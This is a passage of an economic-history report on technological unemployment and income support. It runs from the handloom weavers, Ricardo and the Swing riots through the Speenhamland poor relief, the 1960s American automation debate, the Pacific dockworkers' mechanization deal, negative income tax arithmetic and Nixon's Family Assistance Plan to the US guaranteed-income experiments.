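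The power loom does explain why pay never recovered. In an overcrowded trade, workers normally leave or stop joining until pay picks up. But from the 1820s the price of cloth kept falling as power looms multiplied and improved. By the middle of that decade, one boy working two power looms could weave up to fifteen times as much as a weaver at home. The glut of weavers also slowed the loom's adoption at first, because hand weaving had become so cheap that a factory saved little by replacing it. This fits Allen's argument that high wages had led to the loom's adoption.

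Many weavers had no better work to move to. In 1820 there were 240,000 of them and only 11,000 jobs in power weaving, many of which went to women and children. Spinning was already mechanised, and no other industry in Lancashire was booming. Some weavers also preferred working at home with their families, at hours they chose, to the discipline of a mill. The number of handloom weavers hardly fell until the 1830s, so they suffered from low pay long before they lost their jobs.

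### The minimum wage and the riots of 1826

The weavers tried arbitration as well as the great petitions of the years before Luddism. Parliament passed an act to settle their disputes with employers after both sides asked for one, but it worked badly. Hansard shows that in February 1804 an MP suggested that the House repeal the act if nobody could improve it. That year's amending act worked no better.

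In 1795 a bill to set a legal minimum wage passed its second reading in the Commons unopposed. *The Industrial Revolution* contrasts this with 1808, when George Rose half-heartedly introduced a similar bill for the cotton weavers. According to Hansard, Rose told the Commons that he did not believe in fixing wages and was acting to oblige people who were suffering, though both masters and men had consented to the bill. The following February, Hansard records, the MP Davies Giddy responded to another petition, from Lancaster, by calling a legal minimum "the most ruinous principle". In 1813, 10,000 weavers went on strike. Organising a strike was then a crime, so the authorities jailed strikers, and attempts at state regulation of wages ended.

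The worst year was 1826. In Bolton 1,500 of the 6,000 handloom weavers had no work and another 1,500 had half their usual amount. On 24 April a crowd attacked a mill in Accrington, the first of 21 in three days, and in all the rioters destroyed more than 1,000 power looms. One young weaver remembered the cavalry giving their sandwiches to the crowd on the first day. At Chatterton soldiers fired on some 3,000 people who refused to disperse, and killed six. The rioters had local support well beyond their own trade, and those arrested in Blackburn included a butcher, a farmer and even some power-loom weavers.

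Afterwards several manufacturers agreed to pay a standard rate, which they admitted was a starvation wage. Firms that ignored the agreement undercut them, so they asked William Huskisson, the President of the Board of Trade, for a minimum wage law. Huskisson refused and called the idea "a vain and hazardous attempt" to put the law between labourers and employers. The manufacturers had a good case, since no single firm could afford to pay more than its rivals. But on Allen's reasoning, a legal minimum would have made hand weaving more expensive and so brought in the power loom sooner. The idea came up again before the committee of 1835, and Scottish weavers were still petitioning Parliament for relief that July.

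### Ricardo's chapter "On Machinery"

Ricardo added a chapter on machinery to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821 and opened it by admitting a change of mind. He used to think labour-saving machinery benefited every class, apart from some inconvenience while people changed jobs. He had reasoned that if machines let the same number of workers make four times as many stockings, and customers wanted only twice as many, some stocking makers would lose their jobs, but the money that had paid them would still exist. Its owners would use it to employ people making something else, because people's appetite for goods other than food has no clear limit.

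Ricardo now thought he had been wrong to assume that whenever a country's net income rose, its gross income rose too. Net income goes to landlords and capitalists, while gross income also includes what workers live on. In his example, a capitalist who produces food and other necessities starts with £20,000, with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 for a year's wages. One year he has half his workers build a machine.

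| | Before | While building the machine | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages paid | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Necessities produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Value of machine built | None | £7,500 | None |
| Capitalist's profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

At the end of the building year the capitalist owns as much as before, but £7,500 of it is now a machine. He consumes £2,000 of the £7,500 of necessities as his profit, so only £5,500 remains for next year's wages, and he can hire fewer than half as many workers. His profit has not changed, so he has no reason to object. Ricardo concluded that the workers' belief that machinery often harms them "is not founded on prejudice and error".

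The example depends on strict assumptions. Freni and Salvadori (2016), in *Ricardo on Machinery*, rebuilt it in modern terms and found that it works if, for instance, the economy isn't growing and the machine is useful only on better land, which leaves the general rate of profit unchanged. Any extra output then goes to landlords as rent. If they spend enough of it on goods made entirely by hand, employment recovers. In Freni and Salvadori's version, that takes at least £8,250 of extra rent, more than the £7,500 of wages that the machine removed. They argue that such assumptions serve to isolate the effect and don't mean that it is rare.

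Ricardo expected the damage to be temporary. Cheaper goods would let the rich save more out of the same income, those savings would employ people, and the fund for wages would soon be larger than before the machine reduced it. He also noted that inventions usually spread gradually and mostly absorb new savings. He opposed discouraging machinery because capital would then go abroad and employ nobody in Britain. In an 1821 letter, though, he accepted that if machines could do all the work that people did, there would be no demand for labour.

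Why Ricardo changed his mind is uncertain. The economist John Barton had put a similar argument to him in 1817, and he had rejected it. Acemoglu and Johnson think events persuaded him. He entered Parliament in 1819 and sat on a committee on poor relief, and that August the weavers' anger fed into the mass meeting for political reform that troops broke up at Peterloo, in Manchester. This is plausible, but nobody has found a statement from him that confirms it. Ricardo's chapter also gives the rival explanation of low wages, that soldiers and sailors discharged at the end of a war compete for work and push wages down.

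### Engels' pause and its critics

The weavers' losses would matter less to the general argument if other workers had gained at the same time. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, compares output per worker with the average real wage:

| Period | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1780 to 1840 | +46% | +12% |
| 1840 to 1900 | +90% | +123% |

Allen named the first period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845. In those years, labour's share of national income fell from about 60 per cent to around half, and the share going to profits more than doubled. Allen argues that the new technology needed a lot of capital, which raised profits. Owners invested part of those profits, and once there was enough capital, wages rose with output. Other historians give more weight to bad harvests, the war, and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846.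 Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the later recovery to new tasks in railways and heavy industry, together with trade unions and a wider right to vote.

The economic historian Gregory Clark disputes that there was much of a pause. His figures show real wages rising by 51 per cent between 1815 and 1851, compared with 25 per cent in Allen's figures and 21 per cent in Charles Feinstein's. Allen uses Feinstein's estimates of money wages. In 1983 Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson had estimated that real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. These historians broadly agree about money wages but disagree about prices, above all the price of bread. Clark inferred it from the price of wheat because he thinks surviving bread prices conceal a fall in quality. Allen used the recorded prices of a standard loaf whose quality was defined by law. Allen's evidence is more direct, and he reports that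 Clark's index still shows a pause, though a milder one.

Estimates differ on when ordinary workers began to gain. Average real wages were flat until well into the 1810s on Clark's figures, or until the middle or late 1820s on Feinstein's and Allen's. Economic historians widely agree that they rose steadily from the mid or late 1830s. A labourer who was 20 in 1800 might therefore have seen the first lasting improvement at about 37 on Clark's figures, or at nearly 50 on the others. Joel Mokyr, Chris Vickers and Nicolas Ziebarth note that, by many estimates, wages took longer than an average working lifetime to reflect the growth in productivity. In cotton, the industry that had changed most, factory workers' real wages rose little between about 1820 and about 1850.

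Handloom weavers' real wages fell whichever price index is used. A weaver who was 20 in 1806 had seen weekly pay fall by more than half by 1820, at age 34, and was 54 in 1840, by which time the trade was collapsing. Around mid-century a building labourer in Lancashire earned three or four times as much as a hand weaver. By 1862 only about 3,000 handloom weavers remained.

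## The Swing riots of 1830 and poor relief in rural England

Unlike the handloom weavers, whose pay shrank over half a century, farm labourers in the south and east of England lost one particular job, the winter work of threshing. In the autumn of 1830 they broke the threshing machines that had taken over this work, as the Luddites had broken frames and looms. Labourers could also claim money from their parish when their wages fell short, so their case is relevant to guaranteed incomes as well as to machines.

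### What the threshing machine replaced

Before threshing machines, men threshed grain by beating it with a flail, two sticks hinged end to end. They worked in barns, so farmers could save the job for the months when the fields needed little labour. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, cite an estimate that threshing supplied up to half of a labourer's winter income. They also quote a Canterbury landowner as saying that in a parish without machines, at least fifteen men had work in the barns until May.

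Andrew Meikle invented the threshing machine in 1786. Early models were expensive and unreliable, and they spread slowly until prices fell in about 1810. A horse-powered machine let one worker do the work of five, and a water-powered machine the work of ten. Women and boys could run it, so the men who had threshed with flails gained no new skilled work. Faster threshing also did not increase the amount of wheat to thresh. Very little therefore offset the displacement effect, and landowners kept much of the saving as profit.

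Caprettini and Voth measure the lost work with unemployment returns from 1834. They report winter unemployment of 7.6 per cent where machines had spread and 5.5 per cent elsewhere. These figures look like gaps between winter and summer unemployment, because the paper's summary statistics put the average winter rate at 12.8 per cent and the average gap at 5.5 points. On either reading, unemployment where machines had spread was about two points higher in winter and no higher in summer, as one would expect if machines replaced winter work. The returns cover only about 600 parishes. They also date from after the rioters had attacked hundreds of machines, so the effect in 1830 may have been larger.

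### How the riots spread

The first Swing riot broke out in August 1830 at Elham, a village in Kent. By 1832 there had been more than 3,000 incidents in 45 counties, the largest wave of unrest in English history. Rioters burned barns and ricks, extorted money and assaulted the officials who handed out poor relief. In the second half of 1830 alone they attacked 514 threshing machines. Farmers received threatening letters from "Captain Swing", a fictional figure like General Ludd.

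The rioters mostly wanted higher wages and more work, according to *The Interaction of Structural Factors and Diffusion in Social Unrest* (Aidt and Leon-Ablan, 2021). They also wanted parishes to stop mixing poor relief with wages. Local magistrates relied on volunteers, many of them reluctant, and the riots grew until late November. A new government then took a harder line, and by December the authorities had arrested over 2,000 people. A special commission passed 252 death sentences, most of which the government commuted. The courts transported many other rioters to Australia.

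Most of the rioters were poor, could not read and rarely travelled far. Aidt, Leon-Ablan and Satchell used the date and place of each incident to work out how news of the riots reached the rioters, and summarised the results on the JOP Blog. The news spread mainly by word of mouth, partly at country fairs, while newspapers and the transport network made no difference. Riots also spread more easily to places that had sent many petitions to Parliament, which suggests that experienced local organisers helped. Arrests and troops reduced later rioting in the same area but not elsewhere.

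Aidt and Leon-Ablan estimate that each extra riot with a local cause led, on average, to about three more in other parishes. A machine in one village could therefore have helped to start a riot in another village that had no machines.

### Whether the machines caused the riots

Nobody had counted England's threshing machines, so Caprettini and Voth searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to 1830 for advertisements that mentioned one, usually because a farm was up for sale or lease. They added machines listed in a series of official farming surveys, then compared the locations of the machines with records of unrest in 9,674 parishes. Riots occurred in 26.1 per cent of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6 per cent of those without one.

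Rioters could only break machines where there were machines, so part of this link is automatic. But arson and other unrest were also more common where the machines had spread.

The comparison could still mislead. Farmers who feared their labourers may have avoided buying machines, which would hide part of the effect. Something else, such as large farms with many badly paid men, could also have led to both machines and riots. The records miss most of the machines too. Rioters attacked threshers in 320 parishes, but newspapers had advertised a machine in only 36 of them.

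Caprettini and Voth therefore looked for what economists call an instrument, something that affected whether farmers bought a machine but had no other effect on riots. They used clay soil. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which English farmers tended to grow on lighter land because heavy clay held water and was hard to work. Fear or anger in 1830 could not have changed a parish's soil. If light-soil parishes had both more machines and more riots, the machines are the likely cause, provided that soil influenced riots in no other way.

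Parishes with only heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots than similar parishes with none, which implies about 6.4 riots for each recorded machine. The ordinary comparison, without soil as an instrument, gives only about 0.4. Much of the difference probably arises because the advertisements missed many machines. If they caught about one in nine, as the attacked parishes suggest, the estimate falls to roughly 0.7 riots for each machine in use.

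The argument's weak point is that wheat farms needed many workers at harvest and few in winter, so light-soil parishes may have had more idle and angry men even without threshing machines. Caprettini and Voth checked whether heavy soil went with differences in farm employment, spending on the poor, the share of land under cereals or earlier unrest, and found none. This supports their argument, but the cereals test combines wheat with oats, barley and rye. They also found fewer than 700 incidents in the seventy years before 1830, so they could easily have missed a modest difference in earlier unrest.

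In the working-paper version, *Rage Against the Machines* (Voth and Caprettini, 2017), they also calculate that routes other than machines would have to account for about three-quarters of the soil's effect on riots before the machines' effect stopped being statistically significant. Aidt and Leon-Ablan did not measure machines, but they found more riots in the cereal-growing counties, which fits either explanation. There is good evidence that machines caused some of the riots, but how many they caused is much less certain.

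### Nearby jobs and lost commons

Machines were less likely to lead to riots near manufacturing centres. Caprettini and Voth split the parishes in half by their distance from the nearest of 15 such centres. The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the nearer half as in the farther half, probably because labourers without winter work could look for jobs in town.

Enclosure turned common land into private fields. Many labourers had kept a cow or some sheep on the common, and families that lost this depended almost entirely on wages. The link between threshing machines and riots was markedly stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the land. Aidt and Leon-Ablan found no connection between enclosure and riots overall. Both results can be true, since enclosure might have had little effect on its own but made the loss of threshing work harder to bear.

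Caprettini and Voth call these results suggestive. Their instrument was too weak to use on half the parishes at a time, so they relied on ordinary comparisons, which have the problems the instrument was meant to solve.

### Whether the riots delayed the machines

Hobsbawm thought the rioters of 1830 were the most effective machine-breakers, because threshing machines "did not return on anything like the old scale". Voth and Caprettini tested this in a working paper by counting advertisements for threshing and mowing machines in eight years between 1832 and 1853. A parish at an average distance from the attacks had 42 per cent more machines than a parish where rioters had attacked. Places further from the attacks also had more inventors with patents.

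This evidence is much weaker than their evidence on the causes of the riots. They had no instrumental variable, and they counted machines only in 6,500 parishes within 35 kilometres of an attack. Distance explained almost none of the variation between these parishes. Farmers near an attack might also have kept using machines but stopped advertising them. The abstract and conclusions of the published article omit the claim. A delay is plausible, since a farmer who had lost one machine had good reason not to buy another, but its length and size are unknown.

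### The parish as an income floor

In an article for the LSE, Caprettini and Voth suggest that modern societies should think about welfare and alternative jobs instead of slowing down new technology. The labourers of 1830 already had a kind of welfare, since the Poor Law had obliged every parish since the reign of Elizabeth I to support its poor from a local property tax. In *English Poor Laws*, Boyer uses the economist Mark Blaug's phrase for this system, "a welfare state in miniature".

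In May 1795 bread was very expensive after two bad harvests, and there were food riots. Magistrates in Berkshire met at Speenhamland and decided that a poor family should have an income that depended on its size and the price of bread. If the family earned less, the parish would make up the difference. *In the Shadow of Speenhamland* (Block and Somers, 2003) classes this bread scale as a minimum guaranteed income.

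Clark and Page (2008), in *Welfare Reform, 1834*, describe how such a scale worked at Todenham in Gloucestershire in 1832 and 1833. The parish allowed 1 shilling and 3 pence a week for each person in a labourer's family, plus 2 shillings and 6 pence for the couple. A couple with four children therefore needed 10 shillings. At various wages, chosen here for illustration, the rule gives:

| Father's weekly wage | Parish adds | Family's income |
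|---|---|---|
| 7 shillings | 3 shillings | 10 shillings |
| 8 shillings | 2 shillings | 10 shillings |
| 9 shillings | 1 shilling | 10 shillings |
| 12 shillings | Nothing | 12 shillings |

A father on less than 10 shillings gained nothing by earning another shilling, because the parish cut his allowance by the same amount. His employer could also pay him a shilling less without making him any poorer. A universal basic income avoids both problems because it does not fall as wages rise, and a negative income tax reduces them because it falls by only part of each extra shilling earned.

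Clark and Page found that in 81 of 261 rural parishes with returns for 1832 and 1833, the poor relief floor for a couple with three young children was at least as high as a farm labourer's usual wage. At Stradbrooke in Suffolk, the floor was 12¼ shillings a week and the wage was 8.

### The Royal Commission and the reform of 1834

After the riots the government set up a Royal Commission on the Poor Laws, which reported in 1834 and largely blamed the unrest on poor relief. The commissioners argued that men guaranteed an income worked badly or not at all, and that this lowered output and wages. They added that allowances for children encouraged the poor to marry young and have large families, a point Thomas Malthus had made in 1798. Other critics thought relief kept people in villages that had no work for them.

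Marx and Engels accepted that the system had harmed labourers but blamed the farmers, who they said had cut wages because the parish would make up the loss. Karl Polanyi gave a similar account in *The Great Transformation* (1944). An aide to President Nixon later used the book to argue against a plan for a guaranteed income.

The commissioners' evidence was poor. Block and Somers describe it as mainly hundreds of stories from parish officials, mostly clergymen, and the inquiry almost never questioned anyone who received relief. Many of the complaints about lazy workers concerned schemes that sent the unemployed round to local farmers, who had to take them whether or not they had useful work. One Cambridgeshire employer reported that when he criticised such men's work, they told him to do it himself. These men had no prospect of a permanent job, so their attitude is weak evidence about labourers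 in ordinary work.

Under the Poor Law Amendment Act of 1834, able-bodied people who wanted relief had to enter a workhouse, which officials deliberately made monotonous and confining. Clark and Page find that average spending fell from £1.07 to £0.68 a head in parishes that had spent more than £0.60. Spending hardly changed in parishes that had spent less, probably because most of their money already went to the old and to orphans.

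### The charge re-examined

Block and Somers drew on forty years of research to argue that the bread scale could not have had the effects the commissioners claimed. Few parishes used it for long, and none of the sixteen sampled in Berkshire itself kept to it throughout the period up to 1834. A study of more than 700 parishes in Essex, Kent and Sussex found that spending on relief rose and fell with the price of wheat, in much the same pattern whether or not a parish used the scale. If relief had been addictive, as the commissioners believed, spending should have stayed high when bread prices fell.

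Farm output does not fit the charge of idleness either. Wheat production more than doubled between 1811 and 1834, by one estimate. The number of men in farming rose by only about 8 per cent between 1811 and 1831. Wages fell sharply when the war ended and then recovered a little, although the relief system was still in place.

Block and Somers think the commissioners reversed cause and effect. After 1813 farm prices collapsed and women lost the spinning and other craft work they had done at home. Threshing machines then took much of the remaining winter work, and parishes spent more because families earned less. In this later period parishes used the bread scale mainly to set relief for men without work in winter, so it was closer to seasonal unemployment insurance than to a wage subsidy.

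Their case is strongest on output and timing. It is less convincing on how rare the system was, because they count only formal bread scales as Speenhamland. A parish could top up wages without a bread scale, and the returns used by Clark and Page suggest that this was common.

Clark and Page tested the commissioners' charge with land rents. If relief had only moved money from landowners to the poor, a £1 cut in a farm's poor tax should raise its rent by £1. If relief had also made labourers idle, the rent should rise by more, because the farmer would also get better work for his money. If relief had been replacing wages, the rent should rise by less, because the farmer would have to pay those wages himself.

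Clark and Page estimated that rents across 2,207 rural parishes rose by about £0.25 for each £1 saved on poor relief, after allowing for population, farm employment and enclosure. A simpler estimate was £1.04. Neither suggests a large hidden cost from idleness, though the rents for the years before 1834 are rough because Clark and Page had to estimate them from individual plots of land. They also found little sign that relief had kept surplus workers in the villages, since a cut in relief twice the average size reduced a parish's population by only about 0.7 per cent over the decade.

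The £0.25 figure is stronger evidence in the labourers' defence than in the farmers'. It suggests that farmers had to raise wages when relief fell, so relief had been paying part of their wage bill. Block and Somers doubt that farmers could have shifted wages onto the parish so easily, because a good worker could walk to a better-paid job in the next parish. George Boyer's explanation avoids this objection. He argues that farmers laid men off in winter and left the parish to support them, so that shopkeepers and other taxpayers shared the cost. In his account, the men stayed because their income over the whole year was no worse than elsewhere.

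If Boyer is right, poor relief also made threshing machines more attractive, since a farmer who bought one saved all the threshers' wages and paid only part of the cost of supporting them. But Clark and Page point out that towns in the south-east also paid far more relief than towns in the north, which Boyer's theory does not explain, since few townspeople worked on farms.

Boyer found that relief did raise birth rates, as Malthus had predicted, which supports part of the commissioners' case. But Green, Geisler Mesevage and colleagues estimate in *The New Poor Law and the Health of the Population of England* that the cuts after 1834 raised deaths among children aged one to four by 8 to 10 per cent and shortened rural life expectancy by 2 to 4 per cent. These estimates could be right even if farmers raised wages to make up for the lost relief, because higher wages would have gone to single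 men as well as fathers, whereas the old allowances had grown with each child.

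## The American automation debate of the 1960s and the first guaranteed-income experiments

By the late nineteenth century most economists had stopped worrying that machines would cause lasting unemployment, because living standards were plainly rising. Keynes revived the question in 1930 in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*. He expected technological unemployment to be temporary and worried more about how people would fill their free time. He suggested sharing out the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week.

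Predictions of a much shorter working week were less fanciful than they now sound. According to *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015), the working week in American manufacturing fell from 59.6 hours in 1900 to 50.6 in 1930, and at that pace it would have reached about 25 hours by 2015.

They also found that fears about technology tend to spread when growth is weak. In 1935, during the Depression, the American labour economist Ewan Clague predicted that machines would keep displacing workers faster than the economy could re-employ them. In 1939 Edna Lonigan, an economist at the Department of Labor, replied that unemployment had "little to do with machines". In 1995 the writer Jeremy Rifkin quoted a union leader's forecast that within thirty years 2 per cent of the world's workforce could make everything people needed.

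Mokyr and colleagues argue that such predictions failed because machines could do only a narrow range of tasks. The machines of the industrial revolution replaced strength and dexterity but could not read, compare or reason, and they created work for mechanics, supervisors and accountants. New products then created industries that nobody had foreseen. This explanation is less reassuring about machines that can read and reason, and in 2015 the three historians already found it "frighteningly plausible" that the next time would be different.

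### The Triple Revolution memorandum

The next big American alarm about automation came in the early 1960s. Unemployment had been about 3 per cent at the end of the Korean War, but each later boom left it higher than the one before. Computers had also begun to run assembly lines and do clerical work. The historian Andrew Meade McGee, in *Confronting Automation*, describes a growing "automation panic" in the press and among the public.

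On 22 March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of writers, academics and activists, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum. It described three revolutions, in weapons, civil rights and "cybernation", meaning the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The signers included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and the student leader Tom Hayden. Dissent's *The Triple Revolution* credits the text to W. H. Ferry of the Fund for the Republic, the science writer Gerald Piel and the economist Robert Theobald.

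The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution argued that cybernation would break the link between jobs and incomes. Most people depend on a job for the money they spend. If machines produce more with fewer workers, the displaced workers cannot afford the goods, factories stand partly idle, and other people lose their jobs too. The committee therefore urged the government to replace unemployment insurance and welfare with "an adequate income as a matter of right" for every individual and family. It did not name an amount.

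As evidence, the committee noted that output per hour had risen by more than 3.5 per cent a year from 1961 to 1963, while unemployment stayed at 5.5 per cent or above. It estimated that 8 million people wanted work, twice the official count, which left out many who had given up looking. But three years was a short period from which to infer a revolution, and the economy was recovering from a recession, when output per hour usually rises quickly. High unemployment could equally have come from too little spending.

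The memorandum also proposed public works, cheap housing and the training of 100,000 more teachers a year, to create jobs while society got used to having fewer of them. Theobald and another signer, James Boggs, disagreed with these proposals because they thought machines would take most new jobs anyway. In their view, the proposals suited the old economy better than the coming one.

### The National Commission of 1966

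In August 1964 Congress set up a commission to study the effect of automation on jobs. Its fourteen members included Walter Reuther, the leader of the car workers' union, Thomas Watson Jr. of the computer maker IBM, and the economist Robert Solow. The New York Review of Books wrote that the commission's task was to "exorcise the specter of technological unemployment".

In *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress blamed unemployment on slow growth in spending. It reasoned that to keep unemployment level, total output had to grow about as fast as output per hour and the workforce combined, less any fall in working hours. For the late 1960s it expected output per hour to rise by 2.8 per cent a year and the workforce by 1.9 per cent, with hours falling by 0.3 or 0.4 per cent, so output had to grow by more than 4 per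 cent a year. Between 1953 and 1960 output had grown by only 2.4 per cent a year, and unemployment had risen.

Economic growth nearly doubled after 1960, helped by tax cuts from 1964. Unemployment was 5.1 per cent when Congress passed the law creating the Commission, 4.0 per cent when the Commission finished its report and, according to Conversable Economist (2014), 3.8 per cent when the report was published in February 1966. The Commission concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work".

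It was still concerned about displaced workers. Technology largely determined who lost a job and where. The number of farmers and farm workers fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964, because output per worker rose by 5.7 per cent a year while farm output rose by only 1.4 per cent. Many Black farm workers moved to cities just as factories were cutting the semi-skilled jobs they could have filled.

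The Commission recommended that the government act as employer of last resort, starting with about $2 billion for 500,000 public service jobs. It also wanted a minimum family income. Existing public assistance cut a family's payment by a dollar for every dollar it earned, the same flaw as in the bread scales of the old English Poor Law. The Commission asked Congress to study a negative income tax instead. Reuther and two other union leaders on the Commission signed the report but complained that it lacked urgency.

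Both documents supported an income floor, but for different reasons. The Ad Hoc Committee expected jobs to disappear, while the Commission wanted a floor because the country could now afford it and some people were too old, too ill or too badly paid to support themselves. The Commission's reasons are a stronger basis for a policy because they don't depend on a forecast of job losses.

Events supported the Commission's view of total employment. Unemployment fell to 3.5 per cent in 1969, partly because of spending on the Vietnam War, and the number of Americans in work rose from about 70 million in 1964 to about 99 million in 1979. Unemployment did reach 8.5 per cent in 1975, but by then productivity growth had slowed, contrary to the memorandum's prediction that it would speed up. The Commission limited its forecast to ten years, so its success is weak evidence about the effects of later technology.

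### The longshoremen's bargain

Some trades did shrink, and dockworkers on the Pacific coast were paid for accepting it. Their union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union, had built up rules that kept more men at work. A gang usually had eight men in the ship's hold, a rope sling in many cases could carry no more than 2,100 pounds, and dockers had to unpack and repack cargo that arrived on pallets. According to Keesling's *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* (1979), by 1957 the union had seen trucks and railways taking coastal cargo and had informally decided to let employers buy out these rules.

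The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) let employers change working methods and bring in machines, as long as they did not endanger the men or overload any individual. The minimum number of men in the hold fell to four when machines moved the cargo. In return, employers put $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million. The fund paid for benefits such as early retirement and for a guaranteed number of hours' pay each week.

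The guarantee covered only men who were already fully registered, and only hours lost to the new methods, not to slumps in trade. If the union stopped work in breach of the agreement, employers could reduce their payments by up to $13,650 a day.

Trade boomed instead, partly because of the Vietnam War, and money accumulated in the fund. FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* reports that it held $13 million by 1966, when the union voted to share it out as bonuses of $1,200 each. The next contract dropped the pay guarantee and offered $13,000 to men who retired at 62 or later with at least 25 years' service.

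Then the shipping container spread. Waterfront Action's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement* says that containers cut the work on one ship from 11,088 hours to about 850. Figures in Keesling show the effect along the whole coast:

| | 1960 | 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Cargo (weighted tons) | 19.9 million | 56.5 million |
| Hours worked | 23.8 million | 12.0 million |
| Tons per hour | 0.84 | 4.70 |
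| Labour cost per hour | $4.13 | $15.53 |

Cheaper handling helped to nearly triple the volume of cargo, but workers moved more than five times as much per hour, so total hours worked fell by half. The men who remained did well, since labour cost per hour nearly quadrupled while consumer prices roughly doubled.

In July 1971 about 15,000 dockworkers began a strike that closed the ports for 134 days, not counting a court-ordered break. *Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969–July 1975*, a chronology by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, identifies containers as the main issue in the dispute. The settlement guaranteed 36 hours' pay a week to fully registered men and 18 hours to those in the class below. It also taxed containers that other workers packed near the ports. A federal judge ruled the tax illegal within months, but the pay guarantee remained in place.

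Air Freight News quotes Lincoln Fairley, the union's former research director, as saying in 1979 that membership had declined but nobody had been laid off and earnings had risen. Fairley was hardly neutral, but the contracts support his claim about pay. The people who lost out were those who might have become dockworkers but never got the chance.

Employers also got a bargain. Keesling estimates that they saved nearly $4.1 billion in labour costs between 1960 and 1977, while the funds of 1960 and 1966 together cost $63.5 million. The estimate is too high, because it assumes the same cargo would have come even if handling had stayed slow and expensive. But even a tenth of it would be more than six times what employers put into the funds.

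### How a negative income tax works

A negative income tax covers anyone with a low income, whereas a dockworker's guarantee depended on having had a particular job. The tax has two main settings: the guarantee G, which a person with no earnings receives, and the rate t at which the payment shrinks as earnings rise. A person with earnings Y receives G − tY.

If G is 12,000 a year and t is 50 per cent, someone who earns 10,000 receives 12,000 − 5,000, or 7,000, and ends up with 17,000. The payment reaches zero at earnings of G/t, here 24,000. Above that, the formula gives a negative number, which is the tax the person owes.

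If everyone instead receives a universal payment of 12,000 and pays 50 per cent tax on all earnings, the person who earns 10,000 keeps 5,000 after tax and again ends up with 17,000. The two schemes give the same result at every level of earnings, because Y + (G − tY) = G + (1 − t)Y.

| Earnings | Negative income tax | Universal payment, minus tax | Final income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +12,000 | 12,000 − 0 | 12,000 |
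| 10,000 | +7,000 | 12,000 − 5,000 | 17,000 |
| 24,000 | 0 | 12,000 − 12,000 | 24,000 |
| 40,000 | −8,000 | 12,000 − 20,000 | 32,000 |

The two schemes have the same net cost to the government, 11,000 for these four people, but they look very different in its budget. The universal payment pays out 48,000 and collects 37,000 in tax, while the negative income tax pays out 19,000 and collects 8,000.

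The two schemes also differ in practice. A universal payment arrives whether or not someone has just lost a job, while a negative income tax has to be adjusted after their income changes. Real negative income taxes usually count the income of a whole household, so marrying or separating can change the payment. The two schemes are equivalent only if the same rate applies to everyone, but most proposals for a negative income tax had t fall to the ordinary tax rate once the payment ran out.

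Either scheme could change how much people work. Someone who earns $10 an hour and previously had no support would keep only $5 of each extra $10, and would also have an income to fall back on. Both changes make working less attractive. But someone on the old public assistance kept nothing from an extra hour, and would now keep half. Economists cannot tell from theory which group's response would be larger.

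### Nixon's Family Assistance Plan

In August 1969 President Richard Nixon proposed something close to a negative income tax for families with children. A family of four with no income would get $1,600 a year. Its first $720 of earnings would not reduce the payment, but each further dollar would reduce it by 50 cents, until it reached zero at earnings of $3,920. Unlike existing welfare in most states, the plan covered families with a father in full-time work. Adults who could work would have to accept work or training, apart from some groups such as mothers of young children. Nixon insisted that the plan was not a guaranteed income.

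The House of Representatives passed the plan in April 1970 by 243 votes to 155, but it stalled in the Senate Finance Committee. John Williams, a Republican from Delaware, showed that some families would end up poorer if they earned more, once other benefits were counted. For example, if earning an extra dollar cut a family's payment under the plan by 50 cents, cut its food stamps by 25 cents and raised its public housing rent by 25 cents, the family would keep nothing. Losing free medical care at some income limit would leave it worse off.

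Conservatives disliked adding millions of working people to the welfare rolls, and some southern senators feared losing cheap labour. The National Welfare Rights Organization, which represented welfare recipients, also opposed the plan, because the group wanted $5,500 for a family of four and objected to making mothers work. In November 1970 the committee voted the plan down ten to six, with liberal Democrats joining conservatives. The House passed a revised version in 1971, but the Senate did not accept it. In 1972 Congress agreed only to a federal income floor for old, blind and disabled people.

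In April 1969, before Nixon announced the Family Assistance Plan, his aide Martin Anderson gave him a paper warning about guaranteed incomes. The paper quoted Polanyi's account of Speenhamland, a system under England's old Poor Law. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, the plan's main advocate in the White House, had to have his staff research English history to answer it.

This paper had less to do with the plan's defeat than some later writers claim. Nixon went ahead with the plan four months later, and the senators who stopped it had their own objections. The paper may have strengthened the case for a work requirement, but other advisers also wanted one. Still, the Royal Commission's weak evidence from 1834 delayed the plan and gave its opponents a respectable argument.

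### The experiments

Meanwhile, the US government began four experiments between 1968 and the early 1970s to test the idea. Researchers randomly assigned low-income families to a negative income tax or to a control group that kept the existing system. The guaranteed income (G) and the rate at which payments fell as earnings rose (t) varied among the families on the negative income tax. The governments of Canada and Manitoba ran a fifth experiment, Mincome.

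| Experiment | Families | Who took part | G, as share of the poverty line | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey and Pennsylvania, 1968–72 | About 1,350 | Urban families with a working-age man | 50–125% | 30–70% |
| Rural Iowa and North Carolina, 1970–72 | About 800 | Mostly two-parent families | 50–100% | 30–70% |
| Gary, Indiana, 1971–74 | About 1,800 | Black families, over half headed by women | 75–100% | 40–60% |
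| Seattle and Denver, from 1970 | About 4,800 | One- and two-parent families | 95–140% | 50–80% |
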